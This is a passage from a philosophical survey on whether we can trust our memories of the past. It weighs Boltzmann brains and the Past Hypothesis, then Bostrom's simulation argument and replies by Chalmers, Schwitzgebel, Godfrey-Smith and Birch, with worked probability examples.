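| 1000 CE version | The year 1000 | Records made since then can be reliable |
| Past Hypothesis | The Big Bang | Records from any period can be reliable |

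Wolpert and colleagues then use the requirement of total evidence to decide at which dates we ought to fix the universe's entropy. We have evidence of its entropy now and cosmological evidence of its entropy at the Big Bang, so by this requirement we should fix both. The Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the Past Hypothesis each fix only one. They think the Past Hypothesis arguably violates the requirement more seriously, since cosmologists infer the early value through a very long chain of reasoning.

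Fixing two dates can have surprising results. For a time between them, the formula is

P(middle given start and end) = P(middle given start) × P(end given middle) / P(end given start)

In the example of the ten molecules, all were on the left two minutes ago and two are on the right now. Each molecule has a 0.1 chance of crossing in a minute, and so a 0.18 chance of being on the other side after two minutes. For each molecule now on the right, the probability that it was already there a minute ago is 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.18 = 0.5. For each one now on the left, the probability that it was on the right a minute ago is 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.82, or about 0.012. The expected number on the right a minute ago is 2 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.012, or about 1.1, the figure given earlier. It lies between the 0 at the start and the 2 now.

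But suppose all ten were on the left twenty minutes ago instead of two minutes ago. The same method then gives an expected 4.2 molecules on the right ten minutes ago. The molecules spread out almost evenly and then partly gathered again, so entropy rose and has recently been falling. In *Boltzmann Bridges*, Scharnhorst, Wolpert and Rovelli (2024) found this pattern in a similar gas model and in a random walk. It tends to appear when the time between the fixed dates is longer than the system needs to settle, or when entropy has risen less than the starting point alone would suggest.

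If the universe were like this, the second law of thermodynamics, which says that entropy increases, would have failed in our recent past, though it would still hold over longer periods and in the future. Wolpert and colleagues call this a much weaker relative of the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, and note that it need not make anyone's memories false. They do not claim that our universe is like this. If our universe needs far longer than its present age to settle down, as cosmologists generally expect, the two-minute example is probably the better guide.

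The charge that the Past Hypothesis ignores the present is also less damaging to Albert than to simpler accounts. According to *Present Records of the Past Hypothesis*, he and Loewer calculate probabilities from both the initial state and the observable state of the world today. That observable state includes much more evidence than total entropy, the single number that Wolpert and colleagues follow. The universe would have practically the same entropy whether or not the woman's diary matched her memories, so a model of total entropy cannot be used to measure how much evidence a match provides.

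### Circular and unstable arguments

Wolpert and colleagues find circular reasoning in many attempts to prove the second law. Typically, a physicist specifies how a system starts and then calculates how it will end. Fixing the start seems natural because we remember the past and not the future. But most physicists think we remember the past because of the second law, so the proof depends on the law it was supposed to establish.

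They find the same fault in using experimental records to support the second law, because the only known reason to trust those records is the second law itself. A short calculation shows what such a circle can establish. Let A be "our records are reliable" and B be "entropy was low in the past", and suppose that each makes the other 99 per cent probable. By Bayes's theorem,

P(A) / P(B) = P(A given B) / P(B given A) = 0.99 / 0.99 = 1

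So A and B are equally probable, but that probability could be 0.9 or 0.001. Similarly, physics shows that reliable memories and a low-entropy past support each other, but it does not independently prove either.

The argument for Boltzmann brains has a different fault, which critics such as Carroll call instability. Suppose that reliable records would make the Boltzmann brain hypothesis 99 per cent probable, because they support the laws of physics used in the argument, but that the hypothesis would make reliable records only 1 per cent probable. By Bayes' theorem, the hypothesis is then 99 times as probable as reliable records, so the probability that the records are reliable is at most about 1 per cent. Someone who accepts both conditional probabilities therefore can't consistently be confident in the records, and must give up one of these three commitments. The contradiction does not show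 which one is wrong, so it does not refute the Boltzmann brain hypothesis.

Wolpert and colleagues conclude that the standard argument does not establish the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and that the standard criticisms do not refute it. They say they are not arguing for or against that hypothesis, the Past Hypothesis or the second law. Rovelli and Wolpert were less cautious a year earlier, when they told readers not to worry about the standard argument.

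### Is a low-entropy past the simpler hypothesis?

We could favour the Past Hypothesis without relying on records by giving it a higher prior probability because it is simple. Dogramaci thinks this is the most promising approach, but argues that it proves too much. The philosopher Eddy Chen has described a rival hypothesis on which we live in a Boltzmann bubble. He designed it to predict our present evidence as well as the Past Hypothesis does, so we can favour one over the other only on the basis of their prior probabilities.

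Suppose we prefer the Past Hypothesis because a simple, orderly state billions of years ago would make our evidence probable. Dogramaci points out that under time-symmetric laws, an equally simple and orderly state billions of years in the future would make it probable too. Similarly, pool balls rolling about on one side of a frictionless table may have come from a neat rack or be about to form one. The same reasoning would therefore lead us to expect that future state, and so to expect omelettes to turn back into eggs.

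One could object that we have seen ice melt, which a low-entropy future does not predict so well. Dogramaci grants the point, but replies that Chen's bubble predicts the melting as well as the Past Hypothesis does. If we still prefer the Past Hypothesis because it assigns low entropy to more of history, we should prefer a low-entropy future for the same reason.

He sees three ways out. We could allow people to start with any consistent set of probabilities, but then we could not call believers in a flat earth unreasonable. We could infer that entropy has always risen from the fact that we see it rise around us. He considers this a flimsy basis for a theory of the whole universe, though nobody has worked the idea out properly. Or we could deny that the laws are time-symmetric. He thinks this is the least bad choice, but it makes him uncomfortable because a philosophical worry about scepticism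 seems a poor reason to accept a particular theory in physics.

### Does physics really predict Boltzmann brains?

Norton challenges an earlier step in the sceptical argument. Boltzmann needed to claim only that a system in equilibrium sometimes fluctuates to a state of lower entropy, but the Boltzmann brain hypothesis also requires fluctuations to produce a very specific kind of state, a brain with memories like ours. Norton considers two arguments that fluctuations would produce such brains and finds both fragile.

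One argument relies on Henri Poincaré's recurrence theorem, which says that certain systems eventually return very close to any state they have been in. Since brains exist now, they should exist again. But the theorem applies to systems like a gas in a closed box, with a limited range of possible states and a finite number of moving parts. The universe may not meet either condition, and a gas that expands into infinite space need never return to an earlier state. Even where the theorem holds, brains would recur in the kind of world where they evolved, so it doesn't show that a lone brain could appear in empty space.

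The other argument starts from the decay of a brain. If a brain can break down into a disordered soup, then under time-symmetric laws the soup can assemble itself into a brain. Norton replies that the assembly would also have to stop at the right moment and give way to normal ageing, and that time symmetry does not guarantee this. He adds that the laws may not be symmetric. The weak interaction, which is involved in radioactive decay, does not work quite the same way in reverse. Quantum measurement may also involve an irreversible physical change called collapse.

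The weak interaction is probably a smaller problem for the sceptic than collapse would be. In standard particle physics, the laws are symmetric if you reverse time and also swap matter for antimatter and left for right, which may be enough for Boltzmann's reasoning. Collapse is the kind of asymmetry that Dogramaci hopes for.

Norton also argues that most brains formed by chance would have jumbled memories, and he calls such brains "batty". A year of memories in which the sun either rose or failed to rise each day could take 2³⁶⁵ forms, and in only one of them did it rise every day. Norton notes that a batty brain might merely believe that its memories were regular, but nothing in the hypothesis makes that belief likely either.

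If Norton is right, the woman has less reason to think that physics predicts brains like hers with false memories. But she still has no independent proof that entropy was low when she worked at the bakery. Time-asymmetric laws might not provide one either. Albert thinks we would need the Past Hypothesis even under a collapse theory. And physicists could confirm such a theory only by comparing experimental results with records of how they had set up the experiments.

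## Why simulated or created pasts are harder to rule out

The orderly memories of the woman from the bakery count heavily against a chance origin, but a designer could have given them to her. A designer who wanted her to believe in her past would make her memories consistent, put them in a sensible order and make the older ones fainter.

Her memories are still some evidence of a real past, because some designers would be careless. Suppose one designer in ten is careful and supplies memories just like those of a real life, while the other nine supply noise. As in the earlier example, each memory independently fits the main story of her life with probability 0.9 if it comes from a real life and 0.5 if it is noise. The table shows how strongly her memories favour a real past if they all fit.

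| Number of memories | Real past against chance | Real past against a designer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 357 to 1 | 9.8 to 1 |
| 100 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Each further memory that agrees with the others strengthens the case against chance, but the case against a designer never exceeds 10 to 1. This is because agreement is evidence only against careless designers, who might create memories that conflict. A careful designer would make the memories agree, so the case against one depends on the prior odds.

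### When the simulation started

Much of the current debate about designed origins concerns computer simulations. Whether a simulation would make the woman's past unreal depends on when it started and on what anyone has done to her memory since.

- In a lifelong simulation, the program was already running when she was born. She worked in the bakery, and her memories come from that summer, although the bakery was part of a computation.
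- In a late-started simulation, the program began this morning with her memories already in place. She has never worked anywhere. This is Russell's hypothesis with a computer added.
- In a resetting simulation, the program has run for years, but the designers keep replacing her memories, much as happens to the people in Alex Proyas's film *Dark City*. She has a past, but not the one she remembers.

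A simulation would make the real-past hypothesis false only if it started late or resets, so a reason to think she lives in a simulation is not automatically a reason to doubt that she worked in the bakery.

### Bostrom's argument

The best-known argument that people might live in a simulation comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). Bostrom imagines "posthuman" civilisations, which have most of the technology that physical laws allow. They could run ancestor-simulations, each covering the entire mental history of humankind. He estimates that one simulation would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, so it could run the simulation in a second with about a millionth of its power.

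Bostrom assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious. Let P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. The share of people with human experiences who live in simulations is then

(P × I × N) / (P × I × N + 1)

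Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested, and each interested civilisation runs a million simulations. P × I × N is then 100, and 100/101 of all such people, or about 99 per cent, live in simulations. Since N could be far larger than a million, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level become posthuman.
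2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

He argues that if the third is true, each of us should be almost certain of living in a simulation. Similarly, if you knew that 60 per cent of people carried a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects, you should be 60 per cent confident that you carried it. This principle is broader than Center Indifference because it also applies to people whose experiences differ, as long as nothing in those experiences indicates who is simulated.

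In 2003, Bostrom suggested dividing our confidence roughly evenly among the three possibilities rather than concluding that we live in a simulation. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to put a number on it.

An ancestor-simulation includes everybody's childhood, so the simulation argument does not by itself favour a false past. Bostrom discusses false memories only briefly in his 2003 paper. He mentions that simulators might skip parts of people's lives and give them false memories of the kind of experiences they would have had. He uses this idea in a "farfetched" solution to the problem of evil, in which nobody ever suffers and all memories of suffering are illusions. He also says that if someone noticed an error in the simulation, its director could edit that person's brain or go back a few seconds and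 rerun the simulation. Such changes might make some of that person's memories false and leave the rest alone.

In the 2025 FAQ, Bostrom adds that simulators might be most interested in outstanding people and simulate other people only when they meet an outstanding one. If the woman once served a film star, she might have been conscious only for the five minutes at the counter, and the simulators would have had to supply her memories of the rest of the summer.

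### Would anyone start a simulation late?

The most obvious reason to start a simulation partway through a person's life is to save computation. Bostrom points out that simulators with fixed resources could run a far larger number of simplified simulations than fully detailed ones. He is discussing physical detail, but the same reasoning applies to length. His estimate for an ancestor-simulation assumes 100 billion people who live for 50 years each, or about 18,250 days, and he thinks most of the computation goes into simulating their brains. If supplying memories took no computation, designers who divided their resources equally between ancestor-simulations and one-day simulations of single people would create about 18,250 one-day people for every person with a whole life.

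David Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, puts most of his confidence in large simulations instead, because they contain so many people. Even if there were a million one-person simulations for every simulation of a billion people, a simulated person would be a thousand times as likely to be in a large one. But on the assumptions above about computing power, a million one-day simulations of one person would use less than a ten-millionth of the computing power needed to give a billion people 50 years each. Chalmers's example therefore describes designers who use almost none of their computing power on short simulations.

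Whether designers would divide their resources in this way depends on what they want. Chalmers thinks they would have clear scientific reasons to simulate whole worlds, and finds it harder to see why they would simulate a person with few memories who exists for a few minutes. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, points out that people today run many small simulations as games and research projects, while models of the whole planet, such as climate models, represent people only in aggregate. Designers who wanted to see how an audience reacts to a philosophy talk would need to simulate only a few dozen people in a room for an hour.

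The audience would still need memories, and Chalmers argues these are hard to fake. If designers simulated only New York, and Chalmers remembered a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California, they would need something close to a full simulation of Schwitzgebel to produce his side of the conversation. They would need the same for everyone else New Yorkers remember talking to, and for the people those people mention, so they would soon be simulating billions of people.

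Schwitzgebel replies that the memories might only have to be good enough. He imagines a simulation that started on 1 April 2024 with fossils, old buildings and historical documents already in place. Its designers might find it easier to create plausible records than to simulate millions of years of history, and they could rewrite people's memories if anyone noticed a mistake. Someone who wakes from a nap in a dark room and exists for only a few minutes would have little chance to notice any mistakes.

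Designers could also avoid the difficulty by running one complete history, saving its state this morning and restarting it repeatedly. Bostrom mentions restarting from a saved point as a way to remove errors. Each restarted woman would have richly detailed memories, with almost no extra computation. Convincing memories therefore probably require somebody to have run a detailed past once, but most people who remember that past may not have lived through it.

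### Does a simulated past count as real?

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that people who have always lived in a simulation are mostly right about their world. If physicists discovered that electrons consist of an underlying computation, we would conclude that electrons exist and are made of bits. Chalmers thinks that the computation must have the right structure and the right causal connection to our experiences, but that it makes no difference whether somebody built it or intended it as a simulation. If he is right, a woman in a lifelong simulation really did work in a bakery whose ovens were made of bits.

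In a later essay, Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, defines that hypothesis as the claim that we live in a lifelong simulation. His 2003 paper also considers simulations that started recently, and compares two cases:

| | Beliefs about the past | Beliefs about present surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Someone created you recently, with your memories, in a new simulation | Many are false | Mostly true |
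| You lived an ordinary life until someone connected you to a simulation yesterday | Mostly true | Many are false |

In the second case, Chalmers imagines someone in a simulation who seems to fly to Las Vegas. His word "Las Vegas" still refers to the city in the world where he learned the word, so he is wrong to think he is there, but he is right about where he was born.

On Chalmers's view, therefore, the woman's summer in the bakery happened if a designer produced her memories of it by simulating the shop, the manager and a conscious assistant in full detail. If the designer instead assembled the memories from stock pictures of bakeries, the summer never happened, even in a simulation, and Chalmers does not claim that his view makes such a past real.

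Even if her memory of the bakery is accurate, the events may not have happened to her. Suppose that designers restart a thousand women from the same saved state. All of them remember the bakery accurately, but they are different people, so at most one of them worked there. The others have quasi-memories of someone else's life, and so lack a real past in the sense that matters here.

### Simplicity and motive

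A designed past might deserve low prior odds because it would be less simple than a real one. Chalmers suggested in 2003 that it would be much easier to start a simulation at the Big Bang and let it run than to start it in 1999 with the fossil record intact. According to Schwitzgebel, Chalmers developed the point in *Reality+* (2022), arguing that a global simulation needs only a few simple laws, while a simulated city needs coordinated false memories and fake news from outside.

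Schwitzgebel objects that a planet has simpler laws than an isolated city with a false history, but many more people and objects. Designers might well accept more complicated rules to save that much computing. Simplicity also counts less against pasts copied from a saved state than against invented ones. To start a simulated world this morning with invented memories, a designer must specify an enormous number of details, but copied memories require only a few extra instructions telling the program to stop, save and restart.

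Simplicity can also count against simulations of every kind. In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Schwarz is moderately confident that he does not live in one. He thinks simulation scenarios are less probable before we consider any evidence, and that his evidence is more likely without a simulation. The second reason does not apply to a designer who was certain to produce exactly Schwarz's evidence, but it can still apply to designers in general, because many of them might simulate something else.

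Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, doubts that anyone would have a good enough motive to run a simulation that deceives the people in it. The simulation argument is supposed to show that our scientific picture of the world makes simulations likely, and he thinks it loses much of its force whenever its defenders have to say "who knows why they'd do it?" A research project would hardly need to deceive its subjects so completely, and doing it for recreation would be rather sadistic. The machines' motive in *The Matrix*, using people as a source of electricity, fails because feeding people takes more energy than they produce.

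He also doubts that computers could have experiences like ours, because consciousness may depend on physical features of brains, such as large-scale electrical rhythms. If so, simulated people would need biological brains, and making large numbers of them would take too many resources.

Chalmers replies that simulators would have the same reasons to run simulations as people do now, including science, engineering and prediction. He adds that even a critic should give at least a 10 per cent chance that conscious humanlike simulations are possible, and another 10 per cent that simulators would make many of them. If these are independent, there is a 1 per cent chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, accepts the first 10 per cent but thinks the second figure should be far below 1 per cent. In a reply posted on Schwitzgebel's blog (Schwitzgebel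 2011, *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument*), Bostrom said that we should be diffident, though not necessarily despairing, about working out the motives of posthumans.

These disagreements lead to very different prior odds. Chalmers puts the chance that we live in a simulation at 25 per cent or more, and the chance that it is small, if we do, at 10 per cent or more. A small simulation is then at least 2.5 per cent likely. Schwitzgebel puts the chance that we live in a simulation at only 0.1 to 1 per cent, but suggests that if we do, the chance that it is too small or too recent for our ordinary beliefs to be true might be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. That makes such a simulation between 0.01 and 0.9 per cent likely. A small simulation is therefore more likely on Chalmers's figures, even though Schwitzgebel is more pessimistic about what kind of simulation we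 would be in.

Neither calculation gives the probability of a false past, since a small simulation can have a long history. Chalmers also leaves out simulators who tamper with people's minds, because he thinks "mind control" raises a separate sceptical problem and doesn't require a simulation. Leaving them out is sensible when the question is whether tables are real, but anyone asking about her own past has to consider whether her memory has been tampered with.

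For comparison, Schwitzgebel's *1% Skepticism* (2014) defends giving about 1 per cent credence to all radically sceptical scenarios together, including dreams and simulations. If the woman gave half of that to simulations that started late or reset, the odds against them would be about 200 to 1.

### Doubting the world and doubting the past

Godfrey-Smith thinks that philosophers who doubt the world around them often don't doubt memory enough. They suspend belief in tables and chairs, but still trust their memory of an argument when they return to it after a break. If they suspended belief fully, they would have to doubt their earlier reasoning too, and would be left with about half a second of impressions. He concludes that nobody can reason from those impressions back to ordinary beliefs, unless something present in that moment has only one possible origin, as Descartes thought the idea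 of God did.

Godfrey-Smith argues that someone who suspects she is in a simulation should also suspect her memories. He thinks simulators who rewrite memories, like those in *Dark City*, are as likely as any others. Chalmers disagrees, saying that if simulated objects are real, a person can suspect she is in a simulation without doubting her memory. Godfrey-Smith grants that she can, but asks what reason she would have to trust memories controlled by hidden agents with unknown motives.

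Chalmers is right that living in a simulation doesn't make anybody's memories false, but Godfrey-Smith's question is about which kind of simulation the woman is in. To favour a lifelong one, she needs some idea of what designers want and what resources they have. She bases this on what she remembers about people and computers, but designers could have supplied those memories too. This doesn't show that resetting memories is as likely as leaving them alone. Resetting should be rarer if it takes extra work and serves few purposes, but she has to judge whether it does without independent evidence about the designers.

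### Birch's charge of selective scepticism

Bostrom's argument relies on scientific evidence about how powerful computers could become. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, argues that Bostrom cannot rely on this evidence and also use his indifference principle. He identifies three claims that cannot all be true:

- Good Evidence: scientific evidence supports claims about the physical limits of computing.
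- Impoverished Evidence: my evidence does not support any claim that bears on whether I am simulated, such as that I have two real human hands.
- Parity of Evidence: I know at least as much about what I am made of as about the limits of computing.

Bostrom needs Good Evidence to have any reason to think that posthumans could run so many simulations. He also needs Impoverished Evidence for the comparison with DNA to work, because someone with evidence about whether she carries the sequence should not rely only on how common it is. Accepting both requires him to reject Parity of Evidence, and Birch finds it odd to trust physicists about planet-sized computers while doubting that one has hands.

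Bostrom's FAQ replies to objections of this kind that if we are not in a simulation, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument succeeds, and if we are in one, the third of his possibilities is true anyway. But Birch had already pointed out that one person being simulated does not show that most people are. The real limits of computing might be so severe that simulators need a machine the size of a galaxy to simulate a single observer. They could still give her experiences that make her believe in powerful computers, without building any.

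Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+* offers a different reply: we are probably in a simulation whether or not our evidence about computing is badly misleading. If the evidence is misleading, a simulation is the most likely explanation. If it is not, the original argument shows that we are probably simulated. The first step is doubtful, since scientists could have overestimated future computers through ordinary mistakes. The second works only if nothing else stops civilisations from making many conscious simulated people.

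Birch's objection weakens the case for a late-started simulation more than the case for a lifelong one. A woman in a lifelong simulation that follows its makers' own history could have learned real facts about computers from simulated textbooks. If the simulation started this morning, she never read a textbook, and she remembers whatever the designer chose. But the objection does not show that her past is real, because a hypothesis can weaken the evidence that led someone to it and still be true, as with Boltzmann brains. Godfrey-Smith similarly denies that such instability returns us to our ordinary beliefs.

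The woman also cannot simply appeal to the fact that she worked in the bakery, although Williamson's view of evidence might suggest that she can. Chalmers imagines knowing that nine out of ten zebras in zoos are holograms. Even someone looking at a real zebra should then be 90 per cent confident that it is a hologram. Similarly, if the woman knew that nine out of ten people with memories like hers had come into existence this morning, she should doubt the summer in the bakery even if she had really lived through it. But she does not know this, and Bostrom's argument does not show that it is true.

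### Could a glitch give the designer away?

If simulators make mistakes, some conflicts among memories might be signs of a simulation. Bostrom is very sceptical of reports of "glitches in the Matrix". People would make such reports even if there were no simulation, because people misremember, misinterpret, hallucinate and lie. He thinks these remain the most plausible explanations even if we are in a simulation, since simulators advanced enough to create conscious people could probably prevent those people from noticing errors.

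Ordinary memory errors are so common that most conflicts are hardly evidence of anything stranger. Suppose the woman, in any year of ordinary life, has a 95 per cent chance of finding that one of her memories conflicts with a photograph or another person's account. Even if people in simulations always found such a conflict, finding one would raise the odds of a simulation by a factor of only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. A designer who wanted her memories to seem natural would include the usual number of mistakes, and then finding a conflict would not change the odds.

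A conflict that ordinary error seldom produces would be better evidence. If designers replaced a woman's memories but forgot her diary, she might find years of entries in her own handwriting about a life she does not recognise. Suppose this would happen to one person in a hundred in a resetting simulation and, through illness or an elaborate hoax, to one in a million otherwise. The diary would then favour a resetting simulation by 10,000 to 1. If the odds against such a simulation were a million to one before she found the diary, they would still be 100 to 1 afterwards, so illness or a hoax would remain the more likely explanation.

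Shortcuts in the simulation might also leave physical traces. Chalmers says a simple model may be enough for a bowl of ice that melts while nobody is watching, but a simplified hurricane would affect its surroundings slightly differently from a real one, and careful analysis could in principle detect the difference. Such traces might show that she was in a simulation, but not when it started. Remembering no glitches is also weak evidence against a simulation, because the simulators could have edited her brain to make her forget any she saw.
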